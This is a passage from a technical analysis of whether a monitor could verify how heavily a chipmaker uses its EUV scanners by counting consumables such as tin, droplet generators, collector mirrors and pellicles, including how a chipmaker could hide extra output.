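If the stream never stops, the 6 million undeclared passes use no extra tin, because the chipmaker prints them with droplets that would otherwise have gone into the catcher. In the middle case, the monitor would need to know an honest fleet's normal tin use to within about 9 percent to be sure that a 19 percent excess was significant. But changing the diameter of a 30-micrometre droplet by one micrometre changes its weight by 10 percent. The chipmaker could also explain any excess by claiming that it had left the stream on more often, and nobody outside the fab could contradict it.

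Tin would be more useful for checking a claim that a scanner is off. A chipmaker that had agreed to shut down ten of its twenty scanners should need about 1.9 tonnes less tin a year, whatever the other ten were doing. But the check depends on tracking all of the chipmaker's tin, which is difficult because tin is easy to get.

### Purity, suppliers and recovered tin

The need for pure tin narrows the choice of suppliers a little. A speck a few micrometres wide can block a 5.5-micrometre nozzle, so the tin passes through a filter first. Oxygen and moisture also damage the nozzle, and Tu and colleagues suggest refilling the generator in a vacuum. Fomenkov and colleagues list protecting the tin from contamination as one of the recent advances that let generators run longer. Ordinary exchange-traded tin may contain 0.15 percent of other elements, or about 5 grams in the 3.6 kilograms that a scanner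 uses in a week, so a fab would want a more refined grade.

Fewer firms sell that grade than sell ordinary tin, and a monitor could ask them for their sales. But refining is an ordinary industrial process, and a state with its own tin refiners, such as China, could purify a few extra tonnes without buying anything a monitor would recognise. Solder makers and other electronics firms also buy much more tin than fabs do, so a supplier could hide a delivery to a fab among its deliveries to them.

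Recovered tin weakens the count further. The catcher collects tin that the laser doesn't hit. In the reference fleet at 60 percent utilization, with the stream always on and a dose of 30, it would collect about 63 percent of the tin. If the fab had that tin cleaned and reused it in its generators, its purchases could fall from 3.7 tonnes a year to about 1.4. It could also recover the liquid tin that drains from the vanes, though that would probably be dirtier.

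The difference between the weight of tin that leaves the nozzle and the weight that reaches the catcher would be a better measure of utilization than tin purchases. The laser must have hit the tin that doesn't reach the catcher, so this difference rises in proportion to the number of pulses. For the reference fleet, it would be about 1.4 tonnes a year at 60 percent utilization and 2.1 tonnes at 90 percent, so both it and utilization rise by a factor of 1.5. Inspectors would have to weigh the tin going into each scanner and the tin coming out of each catcher, and keep the drained liquid separate, but with that much access they could count wafers instead.

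### Counting generators instead of tin

The droplet generator meets more of the requirements for a good indicator than tin does. It is a precision unit built for one kind of machine, and it wears out quickly. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports ASML figures that put its life at around 100 hours in 2014 and over 1,000 in 2019. Fomenkov's slides, from later in 2019, give an average of over 700 hours in customers' fabs. The two 2019 figures may measure different things, such as the best units and typical ones.

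Refilling the generator also used to interrupt its operation. Tu and colleagues describe weekly maintenance in which staff release the pressure, let the tin cool, open the generator, insert a new bar and heat it up again. With the NXE:3400C, ASML introduced a generator that can be refilled while it runs. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (Mayer, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) describes scanners with an automated tin supply operating in customers' factories. A monitor counting refills would therefore find fewer interruptions on the newer machines. Generators still need replacing, but more likely because a nozzle is worn or blocked than because the reservoir is empty.

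If each droplet generator lasts 700 hours, a scanner whose tin stream never stops would use 12 or 13 a year, and the reference fleet would use about 250. Random variation in a count that large would be only about 6 percent, even if generators failed without warning. But a generator ages whenever tin flows through it, whether or not the laser fires, so the fleet would use about 250 a year at either 60 or 90 percent utilization.

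If the fab instead stopped the stream whenever a scanner was idle, and each generator lasted 700 hours, the honest fleet would use 150 generators a year and the dishonest one 225. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the monitor would also need to know how long the generators last. If the dishonest fleet's generators lasted 1,000 hours, it would use 158, and the monitor could not distinguish it from an honest fleet whose generators lasted 700. Stopping and starting may also clog the generators and shorten their lives, so a lightly used fleet might need more generators per hour of work than a busy one.

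Droplet generators are much better evidence of how many scanners are running. A working scanner needs a new one every month or so, whether or not it has been declared. If the chipmaker hid ten extra scanners and ran them around the clock, it would need 90 to 125 more generators a year, and it would have to get them from a manufacturer that knows how many scanners it has sold.

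## Collector mirrors and source vessels

Collector mirrors avoid the main problem with droplet generators, which age whenever tin flows through them, even when the laser isn't firing. Nearly all of a collector's wear comes from tin that the laser has hit, so a fab that prints more wafers should use more mirrors. This would have been quite useful for monitoring a decade ago, when a busy scanner needed several new mirrors a year. A busy scanner today may need fewer than one a year, and the chipmaker has a lot of freedom in deciding when to replace the mirror.

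### How a collector loses reflectivity

*LPP collector mirrors* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2013), presented for the German mirror-coating company optiX fab, describes a collector as a shallow bowl more than 66 centimetres across and more than 40 kilograms in weight. Its coating is a stack of 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair reflects a little EUV light, and because a pair is about half a wavelength thick, the reflections reinforce one another. A perfect stack would reflect 74 percent of the light striking it head-on, and Panici and Ruzic put the best real ones at 68 percent. The collector as a whole reflects less, and Fomenkov lists 41 percent for a 250-watt source. Engineers usually quote a decline in reflectivity relative to a new mirror, so a collector that has "lost 40 percent" has gone from reflecting 41 percent of the light to about 25 percent.

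Tin causes most of the decline. Wherever the deposit is more than a few nanometres thick, the mirror reflects almost nothing, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020). Some of the tin arrives as vapour and some as fast ions. When the laser heats a droplet, the electrons escape first because they are so light, and the remaining positive ions repel one another, which drives some to energies of several thousand electronvolts. These ions bury themselves in the coating or knock atoms out of it. Panici and Ruzic consider this erosion the most harmful process, especially when it strips away whole layers. They doubt that a thicker stack would help, because erosion also roughens and mixes the layers that remain. Feigl and colleagues name tin deposits as the main cause of dimming in the NXE:3100, ASML's pre-production scanner,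 and list ion damage, oxidation and blistering as other causes.

ASML protects the mirror with hydrogen. The gas fills the vessel at about 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and flows away from the collector, slowing the ions and carrying tin vapour towards the pumps. EUV light also splits some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which combine with tin on the mirror to form stannane. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) explains that this cleans the mirror as long as tin doesn't arrive too quickly. More gas would stop more debris but also absorb more of the light, so *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes the protection as only partly effective. A thin ruthenium cap over the coating resists oxidation. Feigl and colleagues credit better caps with "huge lifetime improvements".

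Gigaphoton used magnets to steer the ions away instead. *Challenge of high power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2019) reported a loss of less than 0.4 percent per gigapulse over 30 gigapulses, about what ASML had reached with its second production model. Magnets have no effect on neutral tin, and Panici and Ruzic write that most of the debris is neutral.

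Gas cannot stop the larger drops. Tin that settles on the vessel walls can melt and fall on the collector, which sits near the bottom facing upwards. Panici and Ruzic consider this tin, along with tin that clumps together in the vessel, the main cause of the remaining dimming. How much of it lands on a particular mirror is partly luck. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) showed three scanners in customers' fabs, all running at 250 watts, whose collectors lost 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39 percent of their reflectivity per gigapulse. The fastest decline was 1.5 times the slowest, which is also the ratio of true to declared passes in the reference fleet. Across 20 scanners, chance differences of this size would mostly cancel out, but differences caused by how a fab runs and maintains its light sources would not, because they would affect all 20.

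### Changing a collector

To change a collector, engineers have to stop the source, vent the vessel, replace the mirror with a clean one, pump the vessel down again and realign the laser and droplets. Fomenkov gives 120 hours for a swap on the NXE:3300B, 50 on the NXE:3350B and 28 on the NXE:3400B. On the NXE:3400C it takes less than 8 hours. Panici and Ruzic put the downtime at up to 24 hours for many of the scanners installed when they wrote, and at half that or less for the newer design.

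The improvement comes from the *modular vessel*, which has a door just for swapping the collector. Engineers previously had to take apart a large part of the scanner, according to a visitor's account of ASML's factory published by EUV Litho, which runs workshops for the industry. The new vessel also has its own measuring instruments, so the light returns to specification sooner and nobody has to adjust the laser beam by hand.

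At 135 wafers an hour, a fab loses about 3,800 passes during a 28-hour swap and about 1,100 during an 8-hour swap. A five-day stoppage would be fairly obvious to an inspector visiting the fab, but the fab could easily fit an 8-hour stoppage into its routine maintenance.

### Collector lifetimes since 2013

Published lifetimes are hard to compare because some are given in pulses, some in days of firing and some in calendar time, and they do not all refer to the same amount of wear. Feigl and colleagues reported that the longest-lived collector on an NXE:3100 had lasted about 11 months, or 120 gigapulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 28 days of firing. If the source ran at that rate, the laser was firing about 8 percent of the time, and the mirror's 11-month lifetime reflects low use more than a durable coating.

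Reflectivity loss per gigapulse is a better basis for comparison. The table uses Fomenkov's figures for 2018 and 2019 and, for 2021, Chen's summary of an ASML conference update, *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. The last column assumes that reflectivity declines steadily.

| Scanners | Date of figure | Loss per gigapulse | Gigapulses to lose 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B, 80 watts | 2019 | 0.6 percent | 67 |
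| NXE:3350B, 125 watts | 2019 | 0.4 percent | 100 |
| Three scanners at 250 watts | 2018 | 0.26 to 0.39 percent | 103 to 154 |
| NXE:3400B, 250 watts | 2019 | 0.15 percent | 267 |
| ASML's 2021 update | 2021 | 0.05 percent | 800 |

Panici and Ruzic write that fabs typically swap a collector after 100 gigapulses, or when it has lost 40 percent of its reflectivity, which they equate to 24 days of continuous firing. This matches the second row of the table. The 2021 update gives a 10 percent loss after 200 gigapulses, or about 46 days of firing. Collectors were therefore wearing eight times more slowly, although the firing time only about doubled, because the two periods end at different levels of loss.

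A collector mirror lasts more calendar days than days of firing. A scanner printing without a break at a dose of 30 fires its laser only about 62 percent of the time, and even the NXE:3600D is available only about 93 percent of the time, according to SemiWiki. At best, 200 gigapulses therefore take about 80 days and expose about 230,000 wafers. One reader of Chen's post had asked whether the mirror needed changing every 46 days, after about 100,000 exposures, but the 46 days count only firing time. A scanner in the reference fleet would need about five months at the declared 60 percent utilization and a little over three at the true 90 percent.

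ASML's own summaries are also inconsistent. Fomenkov gave a collector lifetime of about 150 gigapulses in 2018 and "> 100Gp" in 2019, although the mirrors were wearing more slowly by then. At the 2018 rates, 150 gigapulses means a loss of 39 to 59 percent, while 100 gigapulses at the 2019 rate means a loss of only 15 percent. Fabs may have started replacing their mirrors after much less wear, or the later figure may be a cautious minimum.

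Panici and Ruzic report that ASML cut the reflectivity loss to 0.04 percent per gigapulse and had only just begun to reach the industry's target of 1,000 gigapulses at 250 watts. For a 500-watt source they assume a loss of 0.08 percent per gigapulse, so reflectivity would fall by half after 625 gigapulses, or 144 days of firing.

More recent statements are vaguer. ASML's sources typically run "well over a year" between collector swaps, according to *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, an article in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. If that means 15 months, a scanner making the 2022 average of about 340,000 passes a year would fire about 350 gigapulses between swaps, and one making a million passes a year would fire about 1,000. At the 2021 rate of wear, the first scanner's collector mirror would lose about 17 percent of its reflectivity and the second scanner's about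 half. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists an "improved collector design" among the changes that took the NXE:3800E's source past 500 watts, but that describes the source's light output and doesn't show how fast the collector wears.

The count responds more slowly when parts last longer. The next table covers one scanner that can make 1,000,000 passes a year, at a dose of 30 and 820,000 pulses per pass. It leaves out the extra pulses that a dim mirror needs.

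| Collector life | Swaps a year at 60 percent utilization | Time between swaps at 60 percent | Time between swaps at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigapulses | 4.9 | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 200 gigapulses | 2.5 | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 625 gigapulses | 0.8 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 gigapulses | 0.5 | 24 months | 16 months |

When mirrors lasted 100 gigapulses, a scanner running harder than declared would have needed its next one about three weeks early, and a monitor could have spotted the pattern within a few months. With a 1,000-gigapulse mirror, the first early swap comes after 16 months. If the reference fleet ran at 90 percent for half a year, made 3 million undeclared passes and then went back to 60 percent, it would use only two or three extra collectors. ASML has a strong commercial incentive to keep making mirrors last longer, so undeclared use will probably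 become even harder to detect from collector swaps.

### The choice of when to swap

A collector slows the scanner as it dims, and Maas and colleagues note that ASML's target of 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E is for a clean collector. A reader pointed out to Chen that a fab can keep slowing the exposure until the scanner becomes unacceptably slow. The mirror has no fixed point of failure, so the fab chooses when to replace it.

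The choice makes a large difference to how many wafers a mirror exposes. Suppose it loses 0.05 percent of its original reflectivity with each gigapulse. A mirror that the fab changes after a loss of *x* has lasted *x* ÷ 0.0005 gigapulses and has reflected, on average, 1 − *x*/2 as much light as a new one:

light per mirror = (*x* ÷ 0.0005) × (1 − *x*/2)

One unit is the light that a new mirror reflects in one gigapulse. At a 10 percent loss, the mirror has lasted 200 gigapulses and delivered 200 × 0.95 = 190 units. At a 40 percent loss, it has lasted 800 gigapulses and delivered 800 × 0.8 = 640 units, or 3.4 times as much.

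The table converts these amounts into passes at a dose of 30, for a scanner that prints 135 wafers an hour with a new mirror. The last two columns apply to the whole reference fleet.

| Loss at swap | Passes per mirror | Wafers an hour just before the swap | Mirrors a year for the declared 12 million passes | Mirrors a year for the true 18 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 230,000 | 126 | 52 | 78 |
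| 20 percent | 440,000 | 117 | 27 | 41 |
| 30 percent | 620,000 | 107 | 19 | 29 |
| 40 percent | 780,000 | 96 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 percent | 910,000 | 83 | 13 | 20 |

The 1,000,000 passes per collector assumed so far for the reference fleet therefore imply that the fab uses each mirror until it has lost about half its reflectivity. If honest fabs replaced mirrors after a 10 percent loss, the monitor would expect 52 mirrors a year. A cheating fleet that waited for a 40 percent loss would use 23, and so would look less busy than an honest one.

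A much smaller change would be enough. If the chipmaker replaced its mirrors after a loss of a little over 15 percent instead of 10, each would deliver 1.5 times as much light before replacement, and the fleet could print all 18 million passes with the 52 mirrors that the monitor expected. It would be hard to prove that the chipmaker had allowed the extra five percentage points of loss for any reason other than to save money.

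Chipmakers have much less room to cheat by delaying mirror swaps if honest fabs already use heavily worn mirrors. A chipmaker that normally swapped at a 40 percent loss of reflectivity would have to wait for an 80 percent loss to get 1.5 times as much light from each mirror, and by then every exposure would take five times as long as with a new one. Waiting until a 50 percent loss would yield only 17 percent more light. A monitor would therefore need to know when fabs normally swap, and published figures range from the 15 percent implied by Fomenkov's 2019 numbers to the 40 or 50 percent in Panici and Ruzic's chapter.

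Delaying a mirror swap also reduces output less than the speeds in the table suggest, because the scanner is slow only towards the end of the mirror's life and always takes the same time to move and swap wafers. Averaged over a mirror's life, the scanner in the example prints about 131 wafers an hour if the fab replaces the mirror at 10 percent and about 117 if it replaces it at 40 percent. A scanner that could make 1,000,000 passes a year with early swaps could still make about 900,000 with late ones, which is almost exactly what the cheating fleet needs.

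How long an honest fab waits to replace a mirror depends on how busy it is. If mirrors were free and each swap took 8 hours, a fab that wanted as many wafers as possible would replace them after about 75 gigapulses, when dimming had lost it as much time as a swap takes. It would lose less than 4 percent of its output. Because mirrors are expensive, fabs wait longer, but a fully booked fab still has more reason to swap early than one with idle machines. An honest fleet at 60 percent utilization might well run its mirrors down to 40 percent and use 15 a year. A fleet secretly running at 90 percent would use up to 78 a year if its managers followed the usual economics. These incentives make hidden use easier to detect, but a chipmaker that knew its mirrors were being counted could replace them less often and lose about a tenth of its speed.

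Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by measuring how much reflectivity each worn mirror had lost. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, has already measured reflectivity at 3,360 points on one of Feigl and colleagues' collectors. Inspectors would add up the percentage points lost across the fleet instead of counting mirrors. For the declared 12 million passes, the total is about 520 points a year if the fab swaps mirrors at 10 percent loss and about 620 if it swaps them at 40 percent, because dim mirrors need more pulses for each pass. The swap point would then change the result by 19 percent, compared with a factor of 3.4 when counting mirrors, and inspectors could correct for the remaining difference because they would know each mirror's loss. They would also need to measure the installed mirrors at the start and end of the year.

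A fab could frustrate this by cleaning a mirror before anyone measured it. TRT World's *New cleaning method for EUV machines* describes how University of Illinois researchers led by David Ruzic used a plasma on ASML equipment to turn tin debris into gas, which a pump then removed. The aim was to avoid taking mirrors out, which is slow. If fabs adopted the method, collectors would last longer and worn ones would look less used than they were. Cleaning does not reverse ion erosion, so inspectors might do better to measure the damage left after all the tin is removed, provided that nobody has recoated the mirror.

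### Dose, power and better mirrors

The number of passes per mirror depends on the dose, even if a fab always replaces mirrors at the same loss. A mirror that a fab replaces at a 40 percent loss lasts about 1.2 million passes at a dose of 20, 780,000 at 30 and 520,000 at 45.

With more powerful sources, each collector mirror lasts for more wafer passes. Between the NXE:3300B and the NXE:3400B, reflectivity loss per gigapulse fell to a quarter while source power rose from 80 to 250 watts. If both sources fired at the same rate, each pulse from the newer one delivered about three times as much light, so each wafer pass reduced the mirror's reflectivity by about a twelfth as much. A monitor who estimated mirror use from the older model would then have expected about 12 times too many mirrors.

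It is less clear what has happened since. *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, in Bits&Chips, reports that ASML's production sources went from about 250 watts to a planned 600. At van Gerven's droplet rate for the 600-watt source, a pass needs about half as many pulses as it did at 250 watts. If a stronger pulse does no more damage than a weak one, each mirror lasts for about twice as many passes. But Panici and Ruzic's estimate for 500 watts assumes twice the loss per gigapulse that ASML had reached at 250, in which case passes per mirror would hardly change. The planned 1,000-watt source fires at more droplets, which produces more debris. Tom's Hardware reports that it will need an entirely new debris collector, so its wear per pulse could differ again.

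Mirror designs also change. Maas and colleagues describe a "Next Generation Collector Module" with higher reflectivity, which raised the throughput of an NXE:3600D from 160 to 185 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and cut the time per wafer from 22.5 to 19.5 seconds. If about 10 of those seconds go to moving and swapping wafers, as on the NXE:3400C, exposure time fell from 12.5 to 9.5 seconds, so the new mirror delivers about a third more light per pulse. The gain would be somewhat smaller if the NXE:3600D spends less time moving and swapping wafers.

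A fab using such mirrors would need about a quarter fewer pulses for each pass, and about a quarter fewer mirrors if the new ones wear at the same rate per pulse. The reference fleet's replacements would then drop from 18 a year to about 14, uncomfortably close to the 12 that the monitor expects. Inspectors would have to record the collector version in each delivery and keep a separate figure for each version.

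### The vessel and the rest of the source

The source vessel is a much weaker indicator of utilization than the collector inside it. Fomenkov gives service times for the parts inside the vessel but no lifetime for the vessel itself. The vessel probably lasts for years, because it has no delicate optical surface and has doors for maintenance. If so, a fab would own about one vessel per scanner plus a few spares, however heavily it used them. Like droplet generators, vessels would be more useful to a monitor for finding undeclared scanners than for measuring the use of declared ones.

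The tin inside the vessel would be more informative. On the assumptions used earlier for tin, the laser hits about 70 kilograms a year in a reference-fleet scanner at 60 percent utilization and about 105 kilograms at 90 percent. Much of this leaves as stannane or drains away as liquid, but some builds up, and engineers presumably have to clean it out more often in a busier scanner. But cleaning uses up no part that an auditor could count, and only the fab or ASML would have a record of it. The cleaning interval on one model would also be a poor guide to the next, because ASML keeps changing how the vessel handles tin. The NXE:3800E, for example, has a new system that Maas and colleagues call the Cold Flow Module.

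The carbon dioxide laser, made up of a seed laser and a chain of amplifiers, stands outside the vessel on the floor below the scanner. If operators kept it firing between exposures, as the Cymer patent proposed, its hours would follow the time the scanner was switched on and would be a poor measure of passes. Laser failures, which Hosler's model treats as unscheduled, would also make the timing of replacements more or less random.

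In the laser's path, the last mirror that steers the beam, just below the plasma, might be more useful. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* names it and the collector as the two optics most prone to contamination. Its wear should also follow the number of pulses, so a chipmaker that delayed its collector swaps to hide extra passes would have to explain why it was still buying so many of these mirrors. They would still be a rougher guide than collectors, because a thin film of tin harms an infrared mirror much less than an EUV mirror, and laser optics probably have more suppliers.

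Some source modules are bought as upgrades, not to replace worn parts. ASML's first 250-watt sources needed a new module in the laser, the seed isolation module, and Fomenkov's 2018 slides show ASML fitting it to scanners already in the field. Deliveries of such modules indicate how fast a scanner can run, which a monitor needs to know to interpret any declared utilization percentage. If the reference fleet's scanners received an upgrade like the one SemiWiki described for the NXE:3800E, from 195 wafers an hour to 220, 60 percent utilization would mean about 13.5 million passes a year instead of 12 million. The chipmaker could still truthfully declare 60 percent, and a monitor who had missed the upgrade would undercount by about 1.5 million passes a year.

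## Pellicles and masks

A pellicle lasts for thousands of wafers, whereas a collector mirror can last for hundreds of thousands. A busy scanner might use a hundred pellicles a year, enough for a monitor to notice heavier use within weeks. However, scanners can also print without pellicles. They do need masks, but a fab buys masks mainly according to how many chip designs it makes.

### What a pellicle does

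The light source and other parts of the scanner shed particles of tin, chromium and iron, some of which land on the mask, according to *Hole-Patterned Pellicles* (2025). The scanner prints a particle on the mask along with the pattern, in the same place in every field of every wafer, until someone detects it. A pellicle is a membrane that catches particles about 2.5 millimetres in front of the mask, where they are too far out of focus to print. It covers about 11 by 14 centimetres but is only tens of nanometres thick.

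It has to be that thin to let enough EUV light through. The light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a pellicle that transmits 90 percent lets through only 81 percent overall. If the NXE:3600D's rating of 160 wafers an hour assumes no pellicle, and the scanner spends 12.5 of its 22.5 seconds per wafer exposing, a 90 percent pellicle slows it to about 142 wafers an hour. ASML's early polysilicon membranes transmitted 78 percent in 2016 and 88 percent by 2021 (Shilov, 2021, *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes*). By then, ASML's prototypes made of metal silicide, a compound of silicon and a metal, had just passed 90 percent, and carbon nanotube membranes made by the Belgian research institute imec had reached 97.7 percent.

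### How the membrane fails

A pellicle heats up as it absorbs light. Shilov quotes an ASML manager who put the temperature at 600°C with a 400-watt source, more than polysilicon can withstand. Metal silicides tolerate that heat, but manufacturers keep making them thinner to let more light through, and a thinner membrane breaks more easily, as *Effect of Grain-Size Control on Mechanical and Optical Properties of ZrSi2 Membranes* (2026) notes. The Finnish company Canatu, which sells rival nanotube technology, warns in *How carbon nanotubes can transform the semiconductor industry* that a silicide pellicle shatters like glass when it breaks and stops the scanner.

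Carbon nanotubes withstand heat better, but EUV light makes the hydrogen in the scanner reactive enough to turn their carbon into gases such as methane. As the membrane thins, it transmits more light for a while. Manufacturers can coat the nanotubes, but the coating absorbs some of the light, reducing the high transmission that made nanotubes attractive.

Pellicles wear from pressure changes as well as from light. The pressure changes whenever the scanner loads or unloads a mask, which bends the membrane. A fab that switches between products several times a day therefore strains its pellicles more per wafer pass than a fab that leaves one mask in place for a week. Damage can also come without much warning. A conference abstract reproduced in *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week* describes pellicle-like films that blistered suddenly at 300°C, although the usual theory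 is that blisters grow gradually.

### How many wafers a pellicle lasts

Published pellicle lifetimes differ by a factor of 25. The shortest come from 2025 results by the Korean manufacturer S&S Tech, which Chen reports in *Mask Contamination*. The transmission of a metal silicide pellicle fell from 92 to 90 percent after four hours of exposure with a 400-watt source, and the pellicle ruptured after five hours. A nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in scanner conditions, but only with a surface treatment and a coating. Nanotubes began to degrade after three hours in reactive hydrogen.

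Three years earlier, S&S Tech had been much more optimistic. *Full size EUV pellicle development for high power* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) described a layered membrane that transmitted more than 90 percent of EUV light and could last for 10,000 wafers at over 400 watts. At 160 wafers an hour, 10,000 wafers take more than 60 hours. The company may have tested a different membrane or used a different test.

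The figure of 5,000 exposures for nanotube pellicles comes from *CNT Pellicles Explained*, a January 2026 post by silentvalue, an investor in Canatu. The writer attributes it to an unnamed late-2025 academic paper connected with ASML, and contrasts it with offline or accelerated tests that gave up to 20,000. A speaker quoted from the paper says that customers are satisfied with how nanotube pellicles print and that "the focus should really be on extending lifetime".

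| Membrane | Reported life | Wafer passes | Pellicles needed for 500,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide, S&S Tech, 2025 | 5 hours | 800 | 625 |
| Coated nanotube, S&S Tech, 2025 | 13 hours | 2,100 | 240 |
| Nanotube, late-2025 paper | 5,000 exposures | 5,000 | 100 |
| Layered membrane, S&S Tech, 2022 | 10,000 wafers | 10,000 | 50 |
| Nanotube, offline tests | up to 20,000 exposures | 20,000 | 25 |

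The first two rows use a rate of 160 wafers an hour. If S&S Tech kept the light on continuously, the hours represent more wafers, because a scanner exposes for only a little over half of its working time. Thirteen hours of continuous light would expose about 3,700 wafers, not far from 5,000. Independent work also suggests that 5,000 is near the limit of current membranes. Kang, Kim and colleagues at Hanyang University in Seoul (*Multilayered EUV pellicle*, 2024) call it "challenging" to keep a membrane stable beyond 5,000 wafers while it transmits more than 90 percent of the light. For a pellicle in production, 5,000 is probably the best single guess, although the evidence is thin.

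### What a pellicle count could detect

If each pellicle lasts 5,000 passes, the reference fleet would use 2,400 a year at its declared 60 percent utilization and 3,600 at its true 90 percent. Chance hardly matters with numbers this large, since the standard deviation on 2,400 would be only about 49 even if pellicles failed at random. A monitor could compare the counts monthly, expecting 200 pellicles and finding 300, and the excess would still be about seven standard deviations. With collectors, the same evidence would take years to accumulate.

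The systematic error remains just as large. To estimate demand at Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, silentvalue assumed 15 million passes a year and a pellicle life of 7,500 passes, which works out to 2,000 pellicles a year. The same blog post also gives a life of 5,000 passes. If pellicles last 7,500 passes instead of 5,000, the reference fleet's true 18 million passes use 2,400 pellicles, the number the monitor expects from a fleet whose operator reports honestly.

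Some of the other conversions are easier for pellicles than for collectors. A dim collector slows each exposure, but the resist still needs the same dose, so about the same amount of light crosses the pellicle. Monitoring would therefore not require knowing how worn the collector was. Dose still matters, as it does for collectors. Source power also matters, and its effect is less predictable, because a stronger source delivers the same dose in less time and makes the membrane hotter. Van de Kerkhof (2024), in *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle*, expects sources of 800 to 1,000 watts to challenge pellicles "to the extreme". Monitoring would require a new lifetime figure after each source upgrade.

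A chipmaker could also try to use each pellicle for longer, as it could with a collector, but it would have less room to do so because a burst pellicle can ruin a mask, while a dim mirror only slows the scanner. Suppose pellicle lives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5,000 passes and a standard deviation of 1,000. If a fab replaced its pellicles at 3,000 passes, about 2 percent would burst first. To hide 50 percent more output, it would have to wait until 4,500 passes, by which point about 31 percent would have burst, a rate few managers would accept.

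The number of products matters more, because a pellicle stays with its mask. A fab that prints a mask's pattern on 2,000 wafers and then retires the product uses one pellicle for those 2,000 passes and wastes the rest of its life. The next table spreads the reference fleet's passes evenly over different numbers of masks. It assumes 20 EUV layers per design, a pellicle life of exactly 5,000 passes, and no pellicles moved between masks.

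| Designs in production | Masks | Pellicles at the declared 12 million passes | Pellicles at the true 18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| 300 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

With 30 designs, each mask prints 20,000 wafers at the declared rate and 30,000 at the true rate, and the pellicle count rises in proportion. With 300 designs, each mask prints 2,000 or 3,000 wafers, and one pellicle is enough in either case. Pellicle counts would therefore be most useful at a fab that makes a few products in large volumes, such as a memory factory or one that prints mostly AI processors, and almost useless at a foundry with hundreds of small customers.

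### Leaving the pellicle off

Chipmakers started mass production with EUV in 2019 without good pellicles, and some became used to working that way. Shilov explains that TSMC and Samsung managed by printing many small chips from each mask. If a mask holds 25 chips, a particle that spoils one of them reduces the fab's output by 4 percent. If the mask holds a single large chip, the same particle spoils every chip on the wafer. The largest AI processors nearly fill the exposure field, so they are among the products that most need a pellicle.

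Samsung was still not using EUV pellicles in September 2025, according to a report in the Korean trade publication TheElec cited by Chen (2025) in *Samsung does not use EUV pellicles*. SemiWiki reported the same year that Samsung remained concerned about pellicle lifetimes, even with the more promising materials. The Taylor factory is due to be Samsung's first to use pellicles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor, Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker*, and Samsung has reportedly ordered 25 billion won ($17.5 million) of equipment to attach, detach and inspect them. *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) still described pellicle adoption as a reported plan.

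TSMC has used pellicles for longer, though exactly how long is unclear. According to a Korean news report translated on the investors' forum thread *Canatu*, TSMC has gradually introduced metal silicide pellicles from the Japanese company Mitsui Chemicals since 2019. Shilov, writing in 2021, expected Mitsui to begin volume sales only that spring. TSMC may have begun with small numbers of ASML's own membranes. Chipmakers rarely publish which layers carry a pellicle, and the *Steering Committee Report* (2025) of the EUVL Symposium, the main EUV conference, described adoption at high source power as "ongoing". A monitor in 2026 would therefore find some fabs that use thousands of pellicles and equally busy fabs that use none.

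A chipmaker trying to hide output could declare the pellicles it uses for its known production and print the undeclared wafers without them. The cost depends on how often particles land on the mask. Chen collects three rates: ASML's 2019 target of one particle per 10,000 wafers, SK Hynix's 2015 report of up to one a day, and Micron's 2025 assumption of one per 20,000 wafers. He adds that a fab without pellicles may need to inspect about one wafer in every 100 to catch a contaminated mask early.

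If the fab inspects every hundredth wafer, a new particle spoils about 50 wafers on average before anyone finds it. At one particle per 10,000 wafers, each layer loses roughly 0.5 percent of wafers, and 20 layers together lose about 10 percent. This assumes the worst case, in which each mask holds one chip and every particle ruins it. The chipmaker would still have about 270,000 of the reference fleet's 300,000 undeclared wafers.

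The loss would be about 5 percent at Micron's rate and about 50 percent at the old SK Hynix rate, with the mask printing some 1,400 wafers a day. Actual losses could be lower, because a fab that finds the defect before etching can strip the resist and print the layer again. The scanner also runs about 13 percent faster without the pellicle, based on the figures above.

In this scheme, the same mask cannot easily print both declared and undeclared wafers unless staff keep taking the pellicle off, so the chipmaker would probably order a second set of masks. At the $300,000 per mask that Shilov gives, a set of 20 costs $6 million, which is very little compared with the value of 270,000 advanced wafers.

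If a fab used far more pellicles than its declared passes required, the chipmaker would therefore have to explain why, though the cause might be a bad batch. But a monitor who found the expected number would learn nothing about wafers printed without pellicles. An agreement could partly close this gap by requiring a pellicle on every EUV mask, which inspectors could check by looking at the masks. Chipmakers would object to losing a tenth of their scanners' speed on layers where they see no need for a pellicle.

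### Who makes pellicles

Few companies can make EUV pellicles, which would normally make a fab's deliveries easier to check. ASML was once the only supplier, but it passed production to Mitsui, as Optics & Photonics News reported in 2023. The Korean companies S&S Tech and FST have developed their own versions with investment from Samsung. The Japanese company LINTEC (2024) announced it was preparing to mass-produce nanotube pellicles.

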